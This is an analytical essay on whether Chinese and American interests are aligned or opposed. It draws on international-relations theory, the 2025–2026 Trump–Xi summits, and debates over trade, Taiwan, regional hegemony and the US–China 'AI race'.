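# Are Chinese and American interests opposed or aligned? Trade, security and the risk of AI catastrophe

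## What it means for two states' interests to be opposed or aligned

China and the United States have the world's two largest economies, and their companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. The two countries trade heavily with each other, but they also arm against each other, restrict sales of sensitive technology to each other and disagree about the future of Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Both would lose if sea lanes closed, if a terrorist group obtained a nuclear weapon, or if there were an AI catastrophe. An AI catastrophe here means mass harm caused by loss of control (AI systems acting against their operators' wishes in ways the operators cannot stop), by criminals or terrorists misusing AI, or by an accident that escalates into war.

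People who agree on all of this still draw different conclusions. Some regard Chinese and American interests as largely aligned, some as fundamentally opposed, and others as aligned on a few dangers and opposed on most other issues. They disagree partly about the two countries, but much of the disagreement arises because they use the word "interest" to mean different things.

### What an interest is

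A state has an interest in an outcome if that outcome would leave it better off, by its own standards, than the alternatives would, so its interests can be described as a ranking of outcomes. Suppose two countries ship oil through the same strait. Their interests there are fully aligned if they rank every possible arrangement for the strait in the same order, and fully opposed if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Most real cases fall between these extremes. For example, two hostile neighbours might each most want the strait closed only to the other, but both still prefer an open strait to one closed to everyone.

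It matters what goes into the ranking. In *Taking Preferences Seriously*, Moravcsik (1997) reserves the word "preferences" for what a state fundamentally wants, regardless of what other states do. He distinguishes preferences from strategies and bargaining positions, among which he counts many declared "interests", such as "containing" an adversary or exercising "global leadership". Hardly anyone wants containment for its own sake rather than as a means to something else, usually safety.

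A state's interests can mean what it wants in the end (safety from attack, prosperity, the survival of its government), what it wants as a means (a bigger navy, its own chip industry), or what its leaders say it wants. Two states can be aligned on one of these and opposed on another. Their ends may be compatible while their means conflict. For example, countries that cannot feed or fuel themselves often try to control the places their supplies come from, and Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives this as part of the explanation for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. He argues that Japan would not have had this motive if an international authority had been able to guarantee access. States can also want the same means for opposed ends, as when two enemies both want a truce, each in order to rearm.

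An observer also cannot infer a state's goals from its behaviour alone. Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, imagines a firm that would most like a quota on competing imports, would settle for a tariff, and likes free trade least. The government would grant a tariff but refuse a quota, so the firm lobbies for a tariff, and anyone who infers its preferences from its lobbying will wrongly conclude that it likes a tariff best. Frieden's historical case is Germany in the 1930s. Its leaders may have responded to the European balance of power much as others in their place would have done, or they may have had unusually aggressive aims, and their actions alone do not settle which. A Chinese shipbuilding programme or an American ban on chip sales is ambiguous in the same way, because either could be motivated by fear or by ambition.

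Frieden concedes that what counts as an end in one dispute is a means in a larger one. A government may want a lead in chips for military strength, and military strength for security. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same rivalry is "basic" merely because one has traced the government's aims further than the other.

### Zero-sum, positive-sum and mixed-motive situations

A poker game among friends is zero-sum because whatever one player wins, the others lose. Sharing a car is positive-sum for two neighbours who used to drive separately to the same office, because both save fuel.

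Suppose a used car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they share an interest in closing the deal. But each extra dollar on the price goes from the buyer to the owner. This is a mixed-motive situation, in which two sides share some goals and conflict on others. Positive-sum situations tend to become mixed-motive once the two sides have to divide the gain.

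In *The Strategy of Conflict*, an early application of bargaining theory to the nuclear standoff, Schelling (1960) treats pure conflict as rare. He writes that it would arise in a war of complete extermination, "otherwise not even in war". Short of that, enemies share at least the wish to avoid the most destructive outcomes. He compares their position to a strike, in which employees do not win by bankrupting their employer and the most successful strike may be one they only have to threaten.

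In a preface he added in 1980, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist of the 1930s who later served as a British defence minister. Strachey told him that he had always known conflict and common interest could exist side by side, but had thought they could be separated. The book persuaded him that they can be parts of one structure. In the strike, the union's leverage comes from the damage both sides want to avoid. Any proposal to keep shared dangers separate from the rest of a rivalry has to account for this, because one side can threaten the other with a danger they both fear.

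### Shared goals and shared aversions

Two states share a goal when both want the same outcome. They share an aversion when both want to avoid the same outcome, though they may disagree completely about what should happen instead. Stein bases his account of international agreements in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) on a closely related distinction.

Stein's example of an aversion is two drivers who reach a crossroads at the same moment, one heading north or south and the other east or west. Neither wants to crash, and neither wants them both to sit waiting. Either driver can safely go first, so they disagree only about who waits. A rule can settle this. Stein considers one that always lets Cadillacs go ahead of Volkswagens, which benefits the same driver every time, and another that gives priority to whoever is on the right, so that the advantage moves around. Both rules prevent the crash,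 but the parties can still fight over which to adopt, and stronger parties tend to get a rule that always favors them, as the first favors Cadillacs.

Drivers mostly follow a rule of this sort without enforcement, because breaking it risks the collision they want to avoid. Stein's other class of problem, the dilemma of common interests, is harder. Both sides would prefer some joint arrangement to what they get by acting separately, but each does better still by cheating while the other complies. His standard case is arms limits, which need a precise definition of cheating and ways for each side to verify that the other is complying.

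Herders who graze a common pasture to ruin all dread that outcome, but Stein points out that it is not the worst one for any of them. Each would rather see the pasture ruined than hold back alone while the others carry on grazing. Two rivals can likewise both sincerely fear an outcome without having a shared aversion of the crossroads kind, though the two situations are easy to confuse. Whether a common fear restrains them or leaves them racing depends on whether either side fears something else more.

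Sometimes each side does what it likes best and both are content. Stein's examples are barter and disaster relief, which need no agreement to govern them.

### Relative gains and the security dilemma

Schelling's bargainers judge a result by their own values, without asking how the opponent did. Realist scholars, who stress that no world government exists to protect states from one another, think this leaves out the most important worry, which is that a partner who gains more from a deal may later be a stronger enemy. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argues that for this reason a state's relative gains (what it gets compared with its rival) often matter more than its absolute gains (what it gets in itself). A state may therefore turn down a deal that would make it much richer.

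Grieco put the idea into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, restates and criticises. In simplified notation:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. U is what the deal is worth to the state after accounting for that gap. In Lieshout's worked example, the state expects 25 units and its partner 60. If k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, and the state barely accepts. If k is 1, the deal is worth −10, so the state refuses, although it would have gained 25 units. When k is very large, almost only the gap matters. Two states that both reason this way are in effect playing a zero-sum game, even when a deal would make both richer.

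Much of the argument over China and America can be put as an argument about k. Since Grieco ties the worry to power and security, k ought to be low for crops and high for technology with military uses, and diplomacy between the two countries does run more easily on the first. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, made the comparison in November 2026 in an interview for Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*: farm trade was relatively straightforward to advance, he said, next to AI and export controls on semiconductors. (Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad.)

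Lieshout's main objection is that Grieco doesn't consider what happens without a deal. A state may hate to see an ally gain more than itself and still join the alliance if the alternative is destruction by a third party. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, adds that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most when there are only two competitors. It matters less as the number grows, because a state that passes up a good bargain then falls behind all the others. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal had assumed away the realist case instead of answering it. If Snidal is right, this concern will hinder cooperation between China and the United States more when their officials see a contest between two powers than when they see many competitors.

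Relative gains can spoil a bargain even between states that understand each other well. The security dilemma can also set states against each other, even when neither means any harm. Jervis defines it as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but a navy built for defense can threaten other states. Before 1914, Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a fleet could also block German trade and cut off German colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German navy was an instrument against Britain, but argues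 that the British often overlooked how their own navy looked to Germany.

States may fail to achieve a goal even when all of them rank it first. Jervis illustrates this with a parable from Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. They all prefer stag to rabbit, but a hunter who doubts the others will chase the first rabbit he sees, and his doubt gives the others good reason to doubt him. Some planners never even consider the cooperative outcome. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on rival British and Russian railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum carefully compares what would follow if Britain built, if Russia built, or if both did, but doesn't mention the possibility that neither would.

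Jervis argues that the security dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. It also eases when a state can survive being cheated, because it can then wait before responding. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the Channel and could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear, while Austria, surrounded by strong neighbours, could not. China and the United States are both very hard to conquer, which ought to ease the dilemma between them. But *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) formally models a feedback loop in which the burden of arming for deterrence makes the status quo less attractive to the state that bears it, which gives its rivals more to fear.

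Jervis (1999), in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, suggests that realists and their more optimistic critics disagree less about how much conflict there is than about how much of it is unnecessary. Better information or a well-designed agreement might help if two states arm because each misjudges the other, but probably won't if they arm because they want the same island.

### Who "China" and "America" are

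"China wants" and "America fears" are shorthand for the views of leaders, ministries, firms and publics, which often differ. Moravcsik describes the state as a representative institution that coalitions of people capture and recapture, rather than as an actor. Every government, in his account, represents some of its people more fully than others, and at the extreme it might represent a single tyrant. On that view, China's one-party system limits whose wishes count, but not to a single person.

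Grieco's argument depends on states calculating like individuals, but he acknowledges a large body of work by scholars who doubt that they do. These scholars, including Graham Allison in his study of the Cuban missile crisis, trace policy to bureaucratic rivalry, small-group pressures and the psychology of individual leaders.

The November 2026 talks show why it is hard to identify a single American interest. President Donald Trump said he would ask China to "do more for our farmers". According to Chen, a farm deal would also help Trump at home, after Republican losses in the midterm elections. It is therefore unclear whether the interest at stake was that of the nation, the farm states or the Republican Party. Interests also differ over chips, since a company that designs them profits from a Chinese customer whom a defence official may want to cut off. Speaking of a state's interest as if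 it were single does little harm where officials act together, as Moravcsik accepts they often do in traditional foreign policy. It misleads where the state is, in his term, "disaggregated", and courts, regulators and ministries each pursue their own policies.

States are also divided because their intentions can change. Jervis notes that leaders committed to the existing order cannot bind their successors, or even their own later selves, to it. Trump put a similar condition on his reassurance to Xi Jinping, China's president, when he said in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

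### The leaders' meetings, 2025–2026

Trump and Xi met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, according to Ng and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In early December, Trump said that Xi would also attend the summit of the G20, a group of major economies, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026).

- **October 2025:** Busan, South Korea.
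- **May 2026:** Beijing.
- **24 September 2026:** Washington, during a three-day state visit by Xi.
- **19 November 2026:** Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.
- **14–15 December 2026 (planned):** Miami, at the G20 summit.

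## The case that Chinese and American interests are largely aligned

Opening the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Xi told Trump that their countries had "more common interests than differences" and should be "partners not rivals". In the transcript, Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026), Trump responded by praising Xi and the American executives he had brought along. He promised a better relationship than ever, but didn't address Xi's claim about common interests.

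The most developed defence of that claim comes from the United States, where the historian Jake Werner directs the East Asia program at the Quincy Institute, a Washington research organisation that opposes the pursuit of American military dominance. He thinks the two countries are heading towards conflict, but he doesn't think their goals are the cause.

### Two powers attached to the same order

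In *Common Good Diplomacy*, published by the Quincy Institute in September 2023, Werner argues that China and the United States are both "status quo powers", states that mostly want to keep existing arrangements. As evidence, he notes that each government accuses the other of tearing down the international order and presents itself as the defender. China grew rich by trading within that order and still depends on its links with most of the world's economies. It has not fought a war since 1979. It does want reforms, such as more say for developing countries in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, but Washington wants reforms of its own.

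Werner explains the hostility in a companion brief, the Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations*. Coke and Pepsi compete, and so do the Sinaloa and Jalisco drug cartels, but only the cartels kill each other. Werner thinks the soft-drink companies respect the rules because each has a stake in a system where the loser can try again, and each can see that its rival has the same stake. Competitors who can't see that their rivals share this stake have a reason to strike first.

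On this account, China and the United States have had two common projects. They worked together to contain the Soviet Union from 1971 until the end of the Cold War, and from the early 1980s both committed to an increasingly open world market. After the 2008 financial crisis, global growth slowed, Chinese firms began to challenge American ones directly, and leaders who felt insecure at home treated more and more issues as matters of national security. Washington went from competing with Chinese companies to shutting them out. It restricted sales of chips and software to Huawei, China's best-known technology company, and Huawei's smartphone sales fell 80 percent between 2020 and 2021.

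Werner argues that such restrictions threaten the Communist Party's claim to rule, which rests on having ended foreign domination and brought development. They also tend to multiply, because each one leaves gaps that seem to call for another, and Chinese retaliation convinces Washington that it was right to impose them.

Werner considers the conflict real, but he traces its zero-sum pressures to slow and unequal growth, a contested shift of power away from the United States, and climate change. Governments could relieve all of these. He suggests that the two countries finance projects in poor countries together, write common guidelines for industrial subsidies and negotiate wider reforms in the G20. American officials would judge each Chinese initiative by whether it eases or worsens the pressures, instead of opposing them all.

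Werner often faults China by that test. The Quincy Institute brief criticises its military behaviour around Taiwan, in the South China Sea and on the Indian border, and its economic coercion of South Korea, Australia and Lithuania. Werner answers doubts that Beijing would cooperate by saying that it already has under Xi, on the Paris climate agreement and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. These cases show that Xi's government can work with Washington, but neither had much to do with the military balance, and both came before the relationship collapsed.

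The more modest of Werner's two recent proposals is to let Chinese companies build factories in the United States if they transfer technology and meet labour standards. Werner (2026), in *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship*, points to a draft European law that would require large Chinese investments to meet four of six such conditions. Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, objects that subsidised Chinese firms could take over the American market and then withdraw, leaving American industry to collapse. Werner calls this catastrophising and recalls similar fears in the 1980s about Japan, whose firms now account for nearly a third of American car manufacturing. But Japan was an ally under American military protection, so the precedent doesn't show how much a country risks by relying on a rival's factories.

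Writing after the Beijing summit, Werner (2026) argues in *An Alternative View of What's Next After the Trump-Xi Summit* that the old peace rested on business elites who profited in both countries while workers lost bargaining power, and that American politicians then turned the resulting anger against China. He therefore proposes higher labour standards worldwide, more public goods and more investment in places that growth has bypassed, rather than confrontation or a return to the old arrangement. This is an ambitious programme, and if lasting alignment depends on all of it, alignment is a long way off.

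### Win-win cooperation and the grand bargain

Chinese officials usually base their case on trade. In April 2025, during a tariff war, the State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). It describes these relations as "mutually beneficial and win-win in nature" and puts trade in goods at $688 billion in 2024. The United States bought 14.7 percent of China's exports that year, and China supplied 13.8 percent of American imports and bought just over half of American soybean exports.

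In response to the worry about relative gains, the State Council Information Office concludes in the white paper that the two sides benefit about equally, counting goods, services and sales by each country's companies inside the other. The United States buys far more goods from China than it sells there, but it had a $26.6 billion surplus in services in 2023. American-owned companies also sold $490.5 billion inside China in 2022, against $78.6 billion for Chinese-owned companies in the United States. Sales are a poor measure of benefit, though, and the white paper's own table gives the American companies' net receipts as only $37 billion. An equal split in dollars also wouldn't reassure someone who worries about which goods have military uses.

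In *Galvanizing Our Peoples into a Strong Force*, a speech to American business and civic groups in San Francisco, Xi (2023) said the fundamental question was "are we adversaries, or partners?" He argued that a country that sees the other as its main competitor will make misinformed policy and get results it doesn't want. On the same day he urged President Joe Biden to help develop a "right perception", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls on China, U.S. to jointly develop right perception* (2023). He told his San Francisco audience that China had no intention of unseating the United States. He also said that the People's Republic had never provoked a war, which is hard to reconcile with its invasion of Vietnam in 1979.

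The official phrase for this is now "constructive strategic stability". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) defines it as stability in which cooperation is the mainstay, competition stays "within proper limits", differences are manageable and peace is expected. In September the two leaders agreed to base it on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026).

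Washington also uses the phrase "strategic stability", but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that Beijing gives it a broader meaning. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, says it includes respect for China's "core interests". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs text calls peace across the Taiwan Strait the two countries' "biggest common denominator", but warns in the same paragraph that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts".

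Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, has spelled out what each side would have to do. Wu (2025), in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*, proposes these exchanges:

| Issue | China would | The United States would |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and investment | Buy more American goods, invest in American factories and open its service industry further | Loosen export controls aimed at China and remove obstacles to Chinese investment |
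| Technology | Restrain its limits on exports of rare earths and critical minerals | Reduce its ban on technology sales and stop blacklisting civilian firms such as Huawei |
| Taiwan | Keep peaceful reunification as its first resort and try to curtail military activity around the island | Use its leverage to prevent moves towards independence, and accept any settlement both sides of the strait accept |
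| South China Sea | Clarify its claims and stop using military superiority to expand control | Intervene less and support China's talks with its neighbours |
| Military encounters | Be more open about its manoeuvres | Rein in close reconnaissance and naval operations near China's coast |
| World institutions | Take on more of the work and cost of leadership | Lead without seeking dominance and discuss how to redistribute voting power |

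Wu thinks the moment is right because China wants a larger role in the world just as Trump wants to shed some of America's burdens. Both countries would avoid a ruinous war over Taiwan. Negotiators would start with economics to build trust for the harder talks on security and institutions.

The table describes a mixed-motive deal, like the used-car sale. Wu's argument shows at most that there is a bargain both countries should prefer to continued rivalry.

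In 2026 Washington moved towards some of Wu's terms without signing such a bargain. Brookings' *Why Beijing Isn't Taking the Bait with Trump* describes how Pentagon leaders eased pressure on China and how Trump blamed Taiwan for tensions in the strait. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States did not support "Taiwan independence", and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

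Relations can be calmer for a year without the two countries' interests coinciding. CSIS's *A Summit of Equals* suggests that both governments are buying time while they face serious problems at home and abroad. Singleton (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, sees "restraint without reconciliation".

### The "AI race" and the shared danger

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, applies the argument about misperception to AI. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* argues that the idea of a race between two countries ignores how much AI development crosses borders, through supply chains, researchers who move between countries and open-source software. The idea also rewards speed over safety, and it creates mistrust because officials who believe that one side's gain is the other's loss will see even a precaution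 as an attack.

Xiao sees a particular danger in the last of these, because "failure can be mistaken for intent". An AI malfunction can look deliberate, so officials could mistake it for a coordinated attack, and AI systems act so fast that there would be little time to find out which it was. Two governments could then end up in a crisis that neither intended.

This is a strong argument for a hotline and for joint exercises on AI failures, both of which Xiao's proposals would allow. It is a weaker argument against the race story, because companies can share suppliers and still race. Also, if talk of a race makes governments and companies hurry, it becomes partly true, so correcting one government's beliefs would not be enough while the other was still hurrying.

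Xiao is also more cautious than Wu. She thinks sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic when trust is so low, and prefers narrow steps, such as agreeing on terminology or exchanging methods for testing AI safety. She wants to separate managing shared risks from competing over capabilities, but admits this is not easy. Schelling's example of a strike suggests one reason it is hard, which is that the danger both sides share is also a source of leverage.

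Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, thinks the instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation between China and America possible where formal regulation fails. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) argues that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe. He is replying to Trump, who said of the AI race that whoever wins it "is probably going to win, period". States with opposed world views have cooperated before, for example to protect the ozone layer and to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Greminger argues that they could do so without trusting or liking each other because they saw the same threat.

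He supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, an idea from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. Governments would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, adds that both governments would suffer if a fanatical group or a rogue state used dangerous AI agents for extortion, and that they should work out together how to prevent it.

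Greminger's conclusion is narrower than Xi's. Countries can ally against one danger while remaining opponents on everything else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. His essay supports the claim of broad alignment only if AI catastrophe is likely or terrible enough that avoiding it outweighs China and America's other disputes.

### The argument in steps

These writers don't all defend the same thesis, but their arguments combine into one:

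1. Both countries depend on open trade and a stable world economy.
2. Neither would gain from a war between them.
3. Some disasters, including an AI catastrophe, would reach both countries wherever they began.
4. Neither country has a fundamental goal that it can achieve only by defeating or subordinating the other.
5. Therefore their interests largely coincide, and their hostility rests mostly on misperception and on pressures they could relieve together.

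Many people who reject the conclusion accept the first three premises. These explain why the two governments could agree in May 2026 on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and on Iran's nuclear ambitions, as ICAS's *A Tale of Two Presidents in Beijing* notes. But two bitter enemies could also both dislike war, poverty and disaster. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because without it the first three show only that the rivals have something to lose.

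The evidence for it is suggestive at best. Xi's assurances are weak evidence on their own, and Werner himself notes that such statements are easy to make. China's long avoidance of war and the benefits it has drawn from the present order are stronger evidence. But Frieden's problem applies here too, because a rising country that hoped to dominate later would have had the same reasons for patience while it was weak.

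Xi and Xiao put more emphasis than Werner on misperception, which better information and regular talks might correct. Werner thinks accurate information would not be enough, because companies in a slow-growing world economy really do take markets and jobs from one another.

### Who runs the order

The strongest objection is that even if both countries want an international order, they disagree over who would run it, much as Stein's drivers disagree over who goes first. The Quincy Institute brief quotes Biden telling Congress in 2021 that Xi was "deadly earnest" about making China the world's most consequential nation, and vowing that it would not happen on his watch. Only one country can hold that place. Similarly, voting shares in the IMF add up to 100 percent, so if China's share rises, someone else's must fall. Wu says the United States has too much influence there.

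Wu replies that leadership can be "a collective effort, rather than a monopoly". He expects the United States to remain the most powerful country for the foreseeable future, even if China's economy overtakes it. He warns that containment would push China to build a rival order, as the Soviet Union did. Werner argues in the Quincy Institute brief on diplomacy that reform would strengthen many developing countries as well as China. Those countries' interests sometimes conflict with Beijing's, so he sees no obvious reason to expect Chinese domination. Snidal's point about many competitors partly supports this.

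This reply works only if a shared order would give the United States safety and prosperity, and if American leaders believe that it would and don't want primacy for its own sake. Wu says China won't challenge the system "as long as it's allowed to thrive", but he doesn't say who would decide whether that condition had been met, or whether China could thrive without Taiwan. Werner has greater doubts about the United States. He asks whether it would ever voluntarily let power spread to other countries, and says Americans have avoided the question for too long.

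## The case that Chinese and American interests are fundamentally opposed

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has made the best-known argument that the two countries' interests are opposed. His answer to Werner's question is that no great power would willingly let power spread to others, and that China would refuse too if it were in America's place. Others think the two countries' interests are opposed because of what the Chinese Communist Party wants, or because they expect AI to give the leading country power over everyone else.

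Politicians tend to mix these arguments, but each implies a different way the rivalry could end. Mearsheimer thinks it would end only if China became too weak to dominate Asia. People who blame the Communist Party think it could end if the Party fell or gave up its ambitions. People who think the rivalry is total only because of AI could stop seeing it that way if AI turned out to matter less than they feared. All of them reject the fourth premise of the case for alignment, that neither country has a fundamental goal it can achieve only by defeating or subordinating the other.

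### Great powers without a world government

While Washington was still encouraging China to grow richer, Mearsheimer (2004) wrote in *Better to Be Godzilla than Bambi* that China "cannot rise peacefully". He was debating Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former national security adviser, who thought China's leaders understood that trying to dislodge the United States would be futile.

In *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021), Mearsheimer starts from the realist point that there is no world government and no state can be certain that a well-armed rival won't attack it. The safest course is therefore to dominate one's own region, becoming what he calls a regional hegemon, and to stop any other great power from dominating another region. The United States became a regional hegemon around 1900 and then helped to defeat or contain four other candidates: imperial Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet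 Union. Mearsheimer expects a rich China to try to dominate Asia as the United States came to dominate the Western Hemisphere, and he expects the United States to try to prevent it.

This account doesn't require anyone to be wicked or mistaken. Mearsheimer says a powerful China would be foolish to pass up the chance, and that its leaders would have the same motive if it were a democracy. He describes the competition for power as "at root a zero-sum game".

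He wishes Washington had imposed harsher trade terms on China in the 1990s, even at some cost to Americans, because the harm to China's much smaller economy would have been far greater. That position gives great weight to relative gains, which corresponds to a very large k in Grieco's formula.

Mearsheimer doesn't expect trade to keep the peace either. In a 2026 interview, *The U.S. Must Prioritize Great Power Competition*, he points out that Europe's economies depended heavily on one another before 1914 and war broke out anyway. He also cites the tariff fight of 2025, when China threatened to cut off the rare earths that American industry and weapons makers need, and Trump backed down. He concludes that trade has made the United States vulnerable. But the episode also fits the view that trade restrains conflict, since the prospect of economic damage made one side retreat.

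In a published exchange about Mearsheimer's essay, his critic G. John Ikenberry concedes that bringing China into the world economy did not make it open or liberal (Ikenberry, Nathan and colleagues, 2022). But China's failure to liberalise is not evidence for Mearsheimer's theory, which implies that a liberal China would have competed just as hard.

The structural argument holds only if China is able to dominate Asia, is willing to try, and would endanger the United States by succeeding.

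On the first of these, Mearsheimer has become less alarmed. In the 2021 essay he wrote that China had four times as many people as the United States and was about 70 percent as wealthy. If it reached half of American income per person by 2050, its economy would be 1.8 times as large. But according to India's World's summary of his 2026 article *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, he now expects that China will still not have overtaken the United States by 2076. China's population is shrinking and ageing, while America can add to its own through immigration. He still regards China as a potential regional hegemon, which he and Joshua Byun of Boston College define as a state that could easily defeat all its neighbours together, even if they had outside help. That would be much harder for China if it never caught up with the United States and America helped its neighbours.

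One objection to the second requirement, published on the international relations website E-IR, is that bids for regional dominance are so risky, and succeed so rarely, that a state whose main concern is survival should normally avoid them. The United States succeeded because it had no strong neighbours and the European powers had little incentive to stop it. Mearsheimer's own list supports the objection, since three of his four candidates lost world wars and the fourth, the Soviet Union, fell apart.

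The strongest objection is to the third requirement. Charles Glaser, another realist, argues that the American homeland would remain "highly secure" whether or not the United States kept its commitments in East Asia (quoted in a talk by Mearsheimer and Byun, 2026). He thinks keeping forces there raises the chance of a war that America doesn't need to fight. Most realists at a Washington workshop in January 2024 were similarly unworried. Of the 14 experts who discussed whether a regional hegemon elsewhere would threaten the United States, only Mearsheimer and Byun thought the threat would be more than moderate.

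They answer that a great power with rivals next door has to keep most of its forces at home, but a regional hegemon can send them abroad. A dominant China could station troops near the United States, arm one of America's neighbours or sponsor insurgents. During the American Civil War, France tried to set up a friendly regime in Mexico. France withdrew after the war. Byun cites the historian Samuel Flagg Bemis, who credits the withdrawal mainly to the rise of Prussia on France's border rather than to clever American diplomacy.

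This is a plausible mechanism, but France had its opportunity because the United States was at war with itself, and neither country had nuclear weapons. If a vital interest means survival, Glaser seems to have the stronger argument. But Mearsheimer and Byun also count prosperity as vital, and it is easier to believe that a China in control of East Asia would restrict American access to its markets. So the structural argument gives strong reasons to expect rivalry, but weaker reasons to think either country's survival depends on winning it. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, Mearsheimer admits that theories like his are "rather crude instruments" and hopes events will prove him wrong.

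He also leaves room for limited cooperation. In the 2021 essay he recommends agreements to avoid incidents at sea and other accidental clashes, along with strong conventional forces and constant reminders of the danger of nuclear escalation. These recommendations make sense only because both sides would lose from a nuclear war, so the relationship as a whole is not zero-sum, even if the contest for power is.

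### The Communist Party as the cause

Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican, chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In their 2024 Foreign Affairs essay, *No Substitute for Victory*, they argue that Xi does not want a stable balance with the United States. They point to Beijing's support for Russia, Iran and North Korea, and argue that Xi sees disorder abroad as an opportunity.

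They therefore think the Biden administration was wrong to try to manage the competition instead of trying to win it. They compare its policy to détente, the easing of tension with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, which they think encouraged Moscow to expand until Ronald Reagan confronted it. They want the United States to spend much more on its military, tighten limits on Chinese access to American technology, and accept more friction with China. For them, victory would mean that China's rulers gave up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and that the Chinese people looked for a less repressive form of government.

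The Party makes Chinese and American interests fundamentally opposed only if its aims require weakening the United States or its allies, and neither deterrence nor good terms could change those aims. A different Chinese government would also need to have different aims, since otherwise the Party is not the cause. Evidence that the Party is repressive or fears democratic ideas at home is not enough, because a government can censor its own citizens without threatening Americans.

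Mearsheimer rejects that last claim. He thinks it is a mistake to portray China as an ideological menace, and describes it as an authoritarian state that embraces capitalism. He argues that communism had little influence even on Soviet foreign policy. He worries more about Chinese nationalism, with its focus on a "century of national humiliation" by foreign powers and its view of Taiwan as sacred territory. Those feelings would probably outlast the Party. If he is right, the United States could get the victory that Pottinger and Gallagher want and then face a popular, elected Chinese government with the same claims.

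Rush Doshi, who had worked on China policy in Biden's White House, replied to them in the same magazine. He warned that confrontation without limits could escalate out of control before the United States had rebuilt its defence industry, and that it would lose America the support of its allies. This is an objection to their policy, since the Party's aims might be irreconcilable with American security even if a campaign against it were foolish. But the two questions are hard to separate, because a government that believes a foreign power wants it gone has good reason to be hostile, whatever it wanted before. As Washington pressed harder, Beijing's behaviour would become weaker evidence of its original aims.

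The ideological argument leaves almost no room for cooperation. Mearsheimer can recommend an agreement on naval incidents because neither side would lose power by it. But if the Party itself is the danger, any agreement that steadies relations or helps China's economy also helps the Party survive. Someone who held this view might accept a hotline to prevent nuclear war, but would have reason to distrust most of the further cooperation it could lead to.

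### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down. The next day, a reporter asked Trump whether it should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that there could be some guardrails but named none, and he suggested that winning would help with the risks.

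Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and lead US negotiator in the AI talks with China, had gone further five days earlier. He said that if China won the race there would be no "day after tomorrow", and that nothing else would matter once it pulled away in AI. According to *美财长贝森特：中国AI一旦领先美军费再多也没用* (凤凰网, 2026), a commentary by the Chinese media group Phoenix, he thought even America's vast defence budget could not protect the country in that case. He was speaking at a Breitbart News event in Washington, according to the Taiwanese report *若AI競賽中國贏了！貝森特：美國將沒有明天、一切不再重要* (魏, 2026). His purpose was partly domestic, since he was criticising local opposition to new data centres.

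The idea is older than this administration. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Axios reporters who interviewed Biden's senior officials in January 2025 and found that every move was meant "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The officials told them nothing else mattered.

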